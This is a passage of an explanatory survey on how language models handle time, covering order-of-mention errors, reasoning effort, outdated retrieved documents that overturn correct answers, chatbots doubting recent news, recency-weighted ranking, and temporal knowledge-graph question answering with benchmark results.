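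A model can draw a wrong inference by mistaking the order in which a text mentions events for the order in which they happened. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a list of 2023 wildfires in no particular order and asked whether the one in North Africa was the earliest. The model answered yes, because that fire was first on the list.

A similar case appears in *Test of Time*, a benchmark by Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2025). They gave the chatbot Gemini Advanced a list of Chelsea's football coaches with their dates and asked who had preceded Mauricio Pochettino. It correctly named Frank Lampard, who had returned in 2023. When they replaced the names with codes, it chose the coach on the next line of the list, who had left before Lampard's return. They suggest that the model had relied on its memory of the real coaches. Without that memory, it may have followed the order of the list.

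The benchmark is designed to prevent both shortcuts. One part contains 2,800 questions about invented entities with names such as E11, so a model cannot answer them from memory. This part also presents the facts in five orders. The questions include who held a role immediately before someone else, who held one role when another began, and in what order several entities held the same role.

### What longer reasoning cures

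Models are much better at ordering known facts when they reason for longer. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also tested models on sorting US presidents, with 20 lists at each of ten lengths from 2 to 43 names. GPT-5, which lets developers set its reasoning effort, sorted every list correctly at medium and high effort. At low effort, its worst result was 95 per cent, for lists of 25 names. At minimal effort, it did about as badly as GPT-4.1 on long lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no errors when it could reason first, but made frequent errors when it couldn't.

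In one published trace, Claude wrote out the presidents' terms of office, then marked the names that were not on its list before giving the answer. Working in steps is a plausible explanation for the improvement, because the model no longer had to recall and compare all the dates at once.

The presidents are an unusually easy case, though. They form a famous sequence that a model can recite, and GPT-4.1 ordered 87 per cent of five-name lists correctly, compared with 45 per cent for historical events. With all 43 names, it put them in almost perfect order but never returned an exactly correct list, mainly because it added presidents who weren't in the question. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman had left out only Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms were not consecutive, so those were the only presidents it could add. The model was probably reciting the sequence it had learned. The paper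 doesn't report results for the reasoning models on historical events, so their perfect scores apply only to the presidents.

Adding a condition made the task harder for models that didn't reason first. Asked to select the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia and then sort them, GPT-4.1 chose the right set in none of 100 attempts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two. With reasoning, Claude succeeded 98 times and GPT-5 100 times.

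Reasoning models can also combine Allen's relations almost perfectly. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) gave models the definitions and asked about every possible composition, along with 26 other questions about the relations. In three runs at high effort, GPT-5.2 answered 193, 193 and 192 of the 195 questions correctly. Across those runs, it made only one error in 507 attempts at composition.

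A model that barely reasons does much worse. The full benchmark covers nine systems of relations, most of them about space. GPT-5.1, which decides for itself how long to reason, used an average of 24 tokens per question and got 22 per cent right. GPT-5 used 4,149 tokens and got 90 per cent right, and GPT-5.2 used 1,845 and got 89 per cent. These models also differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Raising GPT-5.2 to high effort improved accuracy by only three percentage points and increased the cost by 55 per cent.

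The relations are given in puzzles like these, but in a story or a report the model has to work them out from the text. Newer models still make many errors when doing this, even when they reason first. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, five inexpensive models had to give the relation between every pair of events in the 360 stories. Four of them reasoned at medium effort, and the fifth, which had no reasoning setting, produced almost no usable answers.

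The next table shows how many of each model's complete timelines could be true and how often its individual answers matched the human annotators'.

| Model | Complete timelines | Timelines that could be true | Individual relations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 242 | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 222 | 62% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 207 | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 114 | 17% | 59% |

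DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna were about equally accurate, but far more of DeepSeek's timelines were consistent. A story with 17 events, the median in the test, has 136 pairs, and a few incompatible relations among them make the whole timeline impossible. A consistent timeline may still be wrong in many places. Gemini and Qwen were slightly less accurate than a program that always answers "before", which would have been right on 61 to 62 per cent of the same pairs.

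The format made the task harder because each model had to write its answers as a large table, and the scoring program discarded the many rows that had one symbol too many or too few. The models mainly completed the shorter stories, so the figures above are probably better than they would be for long ones.

The paper concludes that the models misread the text more often than they fail to combine relations. Only 4.4 per cent of DeepSeek's errors on events at least two sentences apart were cases where the model had two other relations right that together implied the correct answer. That figure is probably too low, because nearly three-quarters of the model's errors overall were missing answers, and discarding a row often removes the relations needed to infer the missing one. Still, the conclusion fits GPT-5.2's near-perfect results on questions that state the relations outright.

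These models still had trouble with the order of mention, so a flashback can mislead a model even when it has every sentence it needs. When one event came before another, DeepSeek got at least 91 per cent of its answers right if either the story or the accompanying list of events named them in chronological order, but 74 per cent if both named the later event first. GPT-6-Luna fell to 71 per cent when both did.

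Longer reasoning also can't make up for missing evidence. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on documents that change over time, the best score for sorting events was 66.7 per cent when the model received the documents directly. It fell to 31.4 per cent when the system had to retrieve them, because the search missed parts of the timeline.

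## Evidence that has expired

Even a search that finds a relevant document can mislead a model, because the document may describe an earlier period. Developers often add retrieval to cure outdated answers, and the argument that it will do so has three premises:

1. The search finds a document that answers the question.
2. The document's answer is true at the query time.
3. The model relies on the document when its answer is true at that time, and only then.

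If all three hold, the model will answer correctly whatever its memory contains. Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks the assistant with the mid-2022 cutoff who directs the agency. If the search finds the agency's staff page and the model follows it, the model will answer "Chen". If the search finds an annual report from 2016, the model may answer "Ana", which is worse than the "Ben" it would have given from memory.

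### When a document applies

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) calls the property in the second premise temporal applicability. Evidence applies if the query time falls within the validity interval of the fact it reports. The document's date is a separate matter, as four documents about the agency show.

| Document | Written in | Statement | Right director for 2020? | Right director for 2026? |
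|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 2016 | Ana directs the agency | no | no |
| Annual report | 2019 | Ben directs the agency | yes | no |
| Staff page | 2026 | Chen directs the agency | no | yes |
| Official history | 2026 | Ben directed the agency from 2018 to 2023 | yes | no |

The staff page and the official history date from the same year, but only the history helps answer a question about 2020. The same 2019 report that was right for 2020 is wrong for 2026.

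Temporal applicability also differs from the general problem of conflict between a model's memory and a text. The model with the mid-2022 cutoff would answer "Ben" from memory. The 2016 report and the 2026 staff page both contradict that answer, and for a question about the present, the model should reject the report and accept the staff page. Always trusting the text, or always trusting memory, would get one of the two cases wrong.

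### Finding the current page

Search corrects most outdated answers. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff any of the models' developers had reported. With search, the models judged statements about these facts correctly 27 to 42 percentage points more often than without it, and they answered 86 to 95 per cent of open questions correctly.

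Some of the remaining errors occurred because the model didn't open the pages it had found. Enrique Lores took over as chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. On 8 August, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

On the live web, Luna answered from the extracts in the search results, without opening a page, 54 per cent of the time. In a controlled test with seven model configurations, 6.4 per cent of answers based only on extracts were outdated, compared with 1.3 per cent of answers that cited an opened page. The gap could partly reflect which questions led models to open pages. But when Walters and colleagues put the right page into the prompt, Gemma-4-31B never accepted an athlete's former club, down from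 14 times in 50. The smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted it 8 times in 49, down from 16.

When a model gave an outdated answer to an open question and cited a source for it, the source contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. In those cases, a reader who followed the link would have found the correction.

Many retrieval systems also use a re-ranker, a program that sorts the search results before the main model receives them. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions about current facts. Each question came with one passage that answered it and 50 that didn't, including passages from older versions of the same Wikipedia article. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right passage, so a re-ranker that always put it first would score 1. The best score on questions that explicitly asked for the latest fact was 0.66. A re-ranker based on GPT-4o put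 the right passage in the top five 99 per cent of the time but scored only 0.49, roughly what it would get by always putting it second.

The main model may therefore receive an outdated passage along with the current one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that adding an outdated passage to the current one cut the performance of three models by at least 20 per cent. Their prompt gave the current date and each document's last modification date, and told the models to prefer the newest information. When the search returned only outdated passages, the models often gave confident wrong answers, but with no passages they tended to say they didn't know. The models dated from 2024 and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The newer models in Walters and colleagues' test made far fewer such errors.

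### When an old document overturns a right answer

To test the third premise, Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals, cases in which official sources had replaced one answer with another. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platforms' policies. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

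They call it poisoning when an outdated document makes a model abandon a right answer. The rate is:

P = right answers lost after reading the outdated document / right answers given without it

The rate excludes questions that the model already got wrong, so it measures only the harm done by retrieval. When the model loses a correct answer, it may give the old answer instead, or one too unclear to count as right.

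The researchers varied the instructions and the document's label. The neutral label identified the document only as retrieved documentation from a certain year. The other label falsely called it the "most current" documentation. The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The table gives the rates for medical questions.

| Label | Told to follow the document? | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
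|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | no | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" | no | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral | yes | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" | yes | 66% | 76% |

The first row is the best evidence that these models rely on expired documents, because its prompt contains neither a false label nor an instruction to follow the document. The other rows' prompts contain one or both, so a model that follows the document is partly following the prompt. The widest range in the paper, 17 to 91 per cent across four open models and four domains, needs the same caution because it comes from prompts with both. Without either, Llama lost about 15 to 17 per cent of its right answers in law, software and platform policy, and Qwen lost 29 to 44 per cent.

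GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly by itself in every domain, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine. It also lost 12 of 46 right answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't say which prompt it received, but their appendix says the standard prompt for their behavioural tests tells the model to follow the document. The 74 losses in medicine therefore probably measure obedience as well as misplaced trust.

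When told to follow an up-to-date medical document, six open models corrected 97 to 100 per cent of the answers they had got wrong without it, and none of their right answers became wrong. Adding text to the prompt therefore did not in itself cause errors.

Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how often the search returns the current document. Suppose it does so with probability c and returns an outdated one otherwise. Let a be the model's accuracy without retrieval, and assume that the model always follows the current document. Its accuracy with retrieval is then:

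c + (1 − c) × a × (1 − P)

With the neutral label and no instruction, a is about 0.61 and P is 0.37 for Qwen, so retrieval helps if the search returns the current document more than about 37 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.5 in medicine, a is about 0.95 and P is 0.89, so the search would have to return the current document about 94 per cent of the time. When a model already answers correctly without retrieval, adding it can improve accuracy only slightly, while an outdated document can reduce accuracy a lot.

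The artificial format of these tests may have raised the rates. Each test document was a single line with a year and a recommendation, and the prompt template has no place for today's date. A real guideline names its authors and describes the evidence available at the time, which gives a model more clues that the recommendation may be out of date.

Labelling a recommendation "uncertain" doesn't always change a model's answer, though. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the document's date and the current date and asked whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen labelled 86 of the 87 up-to-date recommendations "current" and 76 of the 87 outdated ones "uncertain". But when told to follow the document, it still failed on 36 of 49 questions where it had chosen "uncertain". Llama labelled every outdated recommendation "superseded", but it gave the same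 label to 39 up-to-date ones.

### The same document on two dates

The poisoning test compares documents with different content. To isolate temporal applicability, Ahmed and colleagues also took 50 reversals with an officially documented changeover and kept the old document, the question and the answer options fixed. They changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the document still applied on one date and had expired on the other. The measure is:

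G = share of old answers while the document applies − share of old answers after it expires

A model that always switched correctly would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0, whether it always trusted the document or never did. Two more versions of the prompt stated when the evidence stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
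|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply a stated rule about validity but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates. However, the dates alone don't contain the rule. Suppose a model receives a 2015 summary of *Chevron* and has to answer first as of 2023 and then as of 2025. The summary is older than both dates, and only someone who knows about the 2024 ruling can tell that it expired between them. The model has to recall when the law changed, and Guan and colleagues found in their experiment with medical guidelines that models can seldom place a revision in the right year.

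Once the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare two dates, and the large models seem to use a general ability to do this. The researchers found individual units of the attention mechanism, called heads, that carried the date's effect to the answer. The same heads contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number exceeded a threshold. The low scores in the first column therefore probably reflect missing knowledge more than an inability to reason about validity.

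A document can be too new for a question as well as too old, as when a search for the agency's director in 2020 returns the current staff page. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of mismatch on models from 2024 and earlier. For example, they asked who was US president on 11 July 2007 and supplied a paragraph about Donald Trump's election in November 2024. Text from after the date in the question cut accuracy by an average of 48 per cent in five models, while text from before it cut it by 18 per cent.

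They then removed the dates from the later text. In each cell below, the first figure is for text with dates and the second for text without them.

| Model | Right answers | Answers taken from the later text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% / 59% | 3% / 21% |
| GPT-4o | 57% / 46% | 15% / 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% / 55% | 15% / 26% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27% / 10% | 64% / 88% |
| Phi-4 | 10% / 8% | 78% / 86% |

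The dates helped, since all five models copied from the text more often without them. This fits the previous result. A paragraph stating that Trump won an election in November 2024 gives a date near the start of his tenure, which a model can compare with 2007 without recalling anything. Even so, Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4 took most of their answers from text that was too late, by 17 years in the published example.

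### Rejecting true news

The third premise also fails when a model rejects evidence that does apply. Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and announced that it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him abroad, as Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, the magazine WIRED asked four chatbots why. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity, a service built around web search, also denied the capture and described Maduro as president "as of late 2025".

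Marcus, whom WIRED had asked to explain the failures, writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that the other two chatbots, Claude and Gemini, did not make this mistake. Two days later, Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about the capture and found most of them accurate.

The published replies don't show whether ChatGPT had searched the web. If it hadn't, it was rejecting the user's statement and not a retrieved document. Perplexity's phrase "as of late 2025" suggests that it relied on pages that were written before the attack and had been correct until a few hours earlier. If so, expired evidence led it to reject a true statement.

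Either way, the denials treated a lack of information as proof. How much a model should infer from having no record of an event depends on this ratio:

P(no record | the event happened) / P(no record | it did not happen)

If a famous event had happened well before the cutoff, the training text would almost certainly have mentioned it, so a missing record is strong evidence that it didn't happen. The training text can't record an event after the cutoff, so a missing record is no evidence either way. If a user says that a president was captured after the cutoff, the low probability of a capture on any given day justifies some doubt and a new search, but not the reply "That didn't happen".

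In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 rejected the date when Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access to the model, told it the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date once it could look up live information. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model's later admission that it was suffering from "temporal shock".

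*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a related problem. When a writer used Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news, the model's reasoning trace described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. This may be because a model trained on text up to 2024 has encountered later years mostly in forecasts, plans and fiction.

These are single conversations and don't show how common the error is. Walters and colleagues compared 2,640 trials using stored search results with Luna's answers to the same prompts on the live web. In 568 of the trials, or 22 per cent, the model wrongly rejected a statement. The rate was 45 per cent for prompts on which Luna had made the same mistake and 18 per cent for the others, so some statements seem to be hard for many models. The count doesn't distinguish disbelief from a failure to find the relevant passage, which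 is easy to miss in a long drug label.

A model can also favour newer text at first, then switch to an older claim late in processing. Walters and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a footballer's former club as a known fact and then included his current Wikipedia page. They estimated how strongly each layer favoured each club. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. The page had influenced the model, though not enough to change the answer. When Gemma-4-31B answered wrongly, the old club led throughout the upper layers.

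Making a model rely more on retrieved text would reduce these rejections but increase poisoning. Ahmed and colleagues' instruction to follow the document doubled the share of right answers that Llama and Qwen lost to outdated text. To reduce both errors, a model has to identify which documents apply, and that requires information about when the facts in them started and stopped being true.

### Which version of a law was in force

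Models learn some of these dates during training. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models' recall of such dates for Chinese statutes, without retrieval. Law is a useful case because legislatures publish the date each version of a statute takes effect, and a court may need a version that has since been replaced.

In the benchmark, models give the date a version of a law took effect, identify the version in force on a given date, and answer yes or no on whether a particular version was in force then. For example, the original Arbitration Law was not yet in force on 25 July 1995 but was in force on 2 March 1998, and an amended version took effect on 27 August 2009. Each cell gives accuracy without and with a reasoning step.

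| Model | Effective date | Version in force on a date | Was this version in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% / 86% | 60% / 61% | 64% / 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% / 81% | 60% / 59% | 67% / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84% / 85% | 46% / 58% | 61% / 91% |

Reasoning helped most with the yes-or-no question, probably because the model could recall when the version and its successor took effect, then compare those dates with the one in the question. Guessing would get half of these questions right if yes and no were equally common.

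In 85 per cent of the errors, averaged over all eight models and their settings, the model named the right statute but the wrong version. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out the version label in 60 per cent of these cases. Some of these omissions may be careless formatting, but under the instructions a title without a label means the original version, so a lawyer who followed such an answer would consult the wrong text.

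The yes-or-no result is more relevant to a retrieval system, which already has a document and has to determine whether it applies. With an error rate of 7 to 9 per cent, the check is useful but not reliable enough for court. It also can't detect changes made after the model's cutoff.

### Ranking by recency

Because documents seldom come with an end date, many systems use their age as a substitute. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) gives a typical formula for ranking a document:

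score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age / h)

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question, and h is the half-life, the age at which the recency bonus falls by half. The default here is 14 days. The AI agent OpenClaw uses 30 days, according to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026).

Suppose the agency's 2019 report has a similarity of 0.80 to the question about its current director, and a week-old news item about Chen has 0.60. The report scores 0.56 and the news item 0.63, so the news item ranks first. But if the best page about Chen is a year old and has a similarity of 0.75, it scores only 0.53 and ranks below the report. The bonus is almost zero after a year, so a one-year-old page gets practically no advantage over a seven-year-old one.

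A longer half-life would help here, but no single value suits every subject. *Chronofy* (2026) reports that the best decay rate ranged from zero for stable medical diagnoses to a high value for political events. In the *FRESCO* experiments, an existing method that adds a recency score raised ranking quality from 62 to 78 out of 100 on changing facts but lowered it from 61 to 40 on stable ones. An and colleagues got about the same gain without the loss by improving the instructions to a language-model re-ranker.

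Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that gives equal weight to similarity and recency, plus a small bonus for wording that marks a rule as superseded. Each question had one current and two outdated documents. The table shows how the poisoning rate changed when the re-ranker replaced ordinary search.

| Domain and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
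| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

The re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when it had correct dates. Without dates, the changes were small and none was statistically significant. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never chose the current document, so it did worse than ordinary search.

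Even with correct dates, more than half of the answers remained poisoned. One likely reason is that the formula scales each document's year to the range of years in the whole collection. In a collection covering 30 years, a document three years newer gains only 0.05 points, which a slightly closer match in wording can outweigh. In an earlier, simpler test, a recency rule reduced poisoning from 16 of 66 answers to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. But every question in this benchmark is about the present and every answer has changed, so the newest document is always right.

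The newest document may be the wrong one to use for a question about the past, such as the staff page when the question is who was director in 2020. For such questions, the *Freshness* system first removes everything written after the date in question. This excludes the staff page, but also the official history from 2026, which gives the exact dates of Ben's tenure.

A document's own text can rarely solve this problem, because its authors don't know when someone will replace it. The end date is known only once the replacement appears, and someone then has to add it to the older document's record. A system that keeps such records, for instance in a graph of dated facts, can include the end date in the prompt. When the prompt included it, the two largest models in Ahmed and colleagues' test switched to the new answer in at least 47 of 50 cases.

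## Grounding answers in graphs of dated facts

A program can use the end dates in a graph of dated facts to remove expired facts before passing the rest to the model, so the model doesn't have to identify them. This works only if the graph contains the right facts with the right dates and the program interprets the question correctly.

### Choosing facts by their dates

Ordinary search ranks text by how closely its meaning matches the question. *MemoTime* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two statements about the US presidency, one naming Barack Obama with the dates 2009 to 2017 and the other naming Joe Biden from 2021. The wording is almost identical, so meaning alone gives little basis for ranking one above the other. A temporal knowledge graph stores the dates in separate fields, which a program can compare with the query time.

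For the question "Who directed the agency when it merged?", a program could proceed like this:

1. Look up the merger, which gives 2020.
2. Fetch every record of a director, which gives Ana, Ben and Chen.
3. Keep the records for which start ≤ 2020 < end.
4. Pass what remains to the model.

The program excludes Ana, whose tenure ended in 2018, and Chen, whose tenure started in 2023, so only Ben's record reaches the model. The program needs both the start and end dates, because a start date alone would exclude Chen but not Ana.

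Many graphs give each fact only one date. ICEWS, a database of political events that several experiments below use, records that one party visited, consulted or threatened another on a given day. One date is enough for an event like that, but a directorship needs a start date and an end date.

A program can also require a chain of facts to run in time order. Tan and colleagues define a temporal path as a series of linked facts whose dates never go backwards:

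t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … ≤ tₙ

In their example, Merkel visits Paris in 2012, Paris hosts a conference in 2013, and the EU attends it in 2014. The rule makes sense for events that lead to one another, such as a negotiation and the agreement that follows it. It can go wrong with states. Suppose a graph stores only the date on which each director took office, and a program looks for a path from the other body in the merger to the director:

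> other body, merged with, agency (2020); agency, director, Ben (2018)
>
> other body, merged with, agency (2020); agency, director, Chen (2023)

The dates go backwards along the first path and forwards along the second, so the rule, applied literally, would discard Ben and keep Chen, which is the mistake it is supposed to prevent. To find out who was in office during an event, a program has to test whether the event falls within a tenure, which can't be determined from the order of the two start dates.

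### From a question to a filter

A system must work out the query time before it can filter the graph, and many questions identify that time by an event rather than a date. Four recent systems handle this in different ways.

*A Demonstration System for Faithful Temporal Question Answering* (Jia, Hou and Jin, 2026) describes FAITH, a system that finds the dates a question leaves out. A small language model first fills in a form with the entity, the relation, the type of answer wanted, and a signal such as "before", "after" or "overlap". If the question gives no date, FAITH generates and answers one or two extra questions to find it. For "Which club did Cristiano Ronaldo play for after Juventus FC?", the extra questions cover when his time at Juventus started and ended. FAITH then discards evidence whose dates don't fit. In one demonstration, about an award that the singer Sarah Vaughan received,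 it found the year 1989 and cut 4,047 pieces of evidence to 623. A second program ranked those and kept the best 100.

FAITH searches Wikipedia's text and tables as well as Wikidata, so it can find facts that no graph contains. But it first has to recognise the dates in that text. Jia and colleagues don't explain how FAITH handles a sentence without a date, and sentences about officeholders often have none.

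Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Plan of Knowledge*, have GPT-4o write a plan from three commands: retrieve, rank and reason. For "Who investigated China first after Segolene Royal?", the plan retrieves the date of Royal's investigation, retrieves later investigations, sorts them by date and picks the first. The search uses a small model that Qian and colleagues trained to tell correct facts from copies with the wrong date, relation or entity. A formula then combines the match in meaning with the date. For a "before" question with query time T, it is:

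score = 0.2 × similarity + 0.8 × time score

time score = 1 − (T − t) / (largest gap) if t is earlier than T, and −100 otherwise

A fact from after T scores about −80, which excludes it. Among the earlier facts, date affects the score much more than meaning does. A fact from just before T with a similarity of 0.5 scores about 0.90, while one from halfway back with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.58. This helps if the question asks for the last visit before a certain date, but it would hurt if the question asked for the first, because the oldest facts rank low and the model receives only the top 20.

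*TCC-RAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves fewer decisions to a model. It sorts the graph in advance into lists, such as all of China's visits in date order, or all visits to Iraq. Llama-3.1-8B identifies the entities and the relation in a question. Fixed patterns detect words such as "before", "after", "first" and "last", and a program applies the conditions these words express to the right list. For "Before Mexico, which country did China visit last?", the program finds the date of China's visit to Mexico, keeps China's earlier visits and takes the last of them. The first C in the name stands for "causal", by which Zhang and colleagues mean only an order in time that bears on the question.

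MemoTime is the most elaborate of the four. A model breaks the question into a tree of smaller ones and chooses search tools for each. The system searches the graph both by following links and by meaning, removes paths that break the time condition, and then ranks the rest by meaning. It also saves solved questions and reuses them as examples. MemoTime averages 8.75 model calls and 43 seconds per question, compared with three or four calls and about two seconds for TCC-RAG, although the times were measured on different equipment.

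### Scores on the same questions

Three of the four systems have published scores on the same two benchmarks, but Jia and colleagues report none for their demonstration. MultiTQ has more than 500,000 questions about ICEWS events from 2005 to 2015. Its test set contains 54,584 of them, 29 per cent of which combine conditions, as in "After the Danish Ministry, who was the first to visit Iraq?" TimeQuestions is much smaller and draws on Wikidata, so its facts have start and end years.

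The table gives the percentage of questions for which each system's first answer was right. RTQA is an earlier system that also splits questions but searches by meaning.

| System | Model that answers | MultiTQ | MultiTQ, combined conditions | TimeQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCC-RAG | DeepSeek-Chat | 84.7 | 69.1 | 71.0 |
| TCC-RAG | GPT-4o mini | 81.7 | 64.6 | – |
| TCC-RAG | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 58.0 | – |
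| MemoTime | GPT-4-Turbo | 77.9 | 53.8 | 71.4 |
| MemoTime | DeepSeek-V3 | 73.0 | 45.9 | 67.8 |
| MemoTime | GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 40.3 | 60.9 |
| Plan of Knowledge | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 77.9 | 40.9 | 83.2 |
| Plan of Knowledge | GPT-4o | 66.0 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
| RTQA | DeepSeek-Chat | 76.5 | 42.4 | 65.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the two GPT-4o mini rows, where TCC-RAG leads MemoTime by 17.5 points on MultiTQ. TCC-RAG also uses a smaller model for the preparatory work. For this kind of question, sorted lists and fixed rules seem to work better than letting a model plan the search.

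The published leads over earlier work are less reliable. Tan and colleagues report that MemoTime beat TempAgent, the strongest baseline in their comparison, by 24 points, but MemoTime ran on GPT-4-Turbo and TempAgent on the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Qian and colleagues list TempAgent at 70.2 per cent, which would cut the lead to 7.7 points.

A more serious problem with TimeQuestions is that its training and test questions partly overlap, as Zhang and colleagues found, so a model fine-tuned on the training questions may have learned some of the test answers. They therefore replaced the fine-tuned model in TimeR4, an earlier system, with an ordinary DeepSeek model. TimeR4 then scored 61.7 per cent, compared with 78.1 in Qian and colleagues' table and 64.8 in Tan and colleagues'. The 83.2 per cent for Plan of Knowledge also comes from a fine-tuned model. The same method scored 67.1 with GPT-4o, which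 was not fine-tuned, but some of that difference arose because GPT-4o often answered "May" when the answer key had "2012-05" and was marked wrong.

### What the dates add to the search

A system may score well simply because the graph contains answers the model didn't know. This is a real possibility for MultiTQ, whose events are so obscure that DeepSeek-Chat answered only 10.4 per cent of the questions from memory.

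Experiments in two of the papers allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from the component that handles time, which is the sorted lists in TCC-RAG and the date formula in Plan of Knowledge. In the next table, the first column of figures is for answering without the graph, and the second is for a search without that component. The last column, calculated from the others, is the component's share of the total gain.

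| System and questions | No graph | Search without the time component | Full system | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCC-RAG, all | 10.4 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 27% |
| TCC-RAG, one condition | 12.9 | 83.7 | 91.1 | 9% |
| TCC-RAG, combined conditions | 3.4 | 12.7 | 69.1 | 86% |
| Plan of Knowledge, all | 32.0 | 71.0 | 77.9 | 15% |
| Plan of Knowledge, one condition | 36.3 | 87.4 | 92.9 | 10% |
| Plan of Knowledge, combined conditions | 21.2 | 30.5 | 40.9 | 53% |

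Most of the overall gain came from access to the facts. For questions with a single condition, a search by meaning was nearly enough, probably because the date in the question also appears in the text of the matching fact. For questions with combined conditions, it was close to useless for TCC-RAG. A search for "the first to visit Iraq after the Danish Ministry" is unlikely to rank the right visitor highly, because the question contains neither the visitor's name nor the date.

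These shares are only approximate. TCC-RAG's sorted lists also match the entity and the relation exactly, so some of their contribution has nothing to do with time. The figures for Plan of Knowledge understate the contribution of time, because its search model had already learned to avoid wrong dates before the formula was applied. Tan and colleagues removed all retrieval from MemoTime, which lowered its score from 64.2 to 11.2 per cent, but they never switched off the time filter by itself, so there is no comparable figure for MemoTime.

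The agency question is closest to the "implicit" questions in TimeQuestions, which name an event instead of a date. Plan of Knowledge got 85.3 per cent of these 292 questions right with the date formula and 57.3 per cent without it. The sample is small, and overlap with the training set may have raised both figures, but neither easily explains a drop of 28 points. So the time filter matters most for the questions that are most likely to produce an impossible chain.

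### Forecasting is a different task

Much research on temporal knowledge graphs instead aims to predict facts that the graph doesn't contain yet. For a forecasting question, such as whom a government will consult next Tuesday, the system receives a subject, a relation and a later date, and ranks the possible answers.

In *Temporal Evidence-Parameter Co-Alignment for LLM Reasoning over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, Wang (2026) presents TEPCA, a system meant to correct outdated answers and retrieved chains that are plausible but chronologically inconsistent. However, all of its tests on dated graphs are forecasting tasks.

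TEPCA starts with random walks through the graph to collect background for the question. From an entity, the walk moves along one of its recorded facts. The probability of choosing a fact dated t, for a question about time T, is:

P = e^(−λ(T − t)) / (the sum of e^(−λ(T − t′)) over all facts with dates t′ earlier than T)

This applies if t is earlier than T, and otherwise P is zero. Wang sets λ to 0.1. As an illustration, take the agency in 2020, count time in years, and treat each director's appointment as a fact with a single date:

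| Appointment | Years before 2020 | e^(−0.1 × years) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 2012 | 8 | 0.45 | 35% |
| Ben, 2018 | 2 | 0.82 | 65% |
| Chen, 2023 | – | 0 | 0% |

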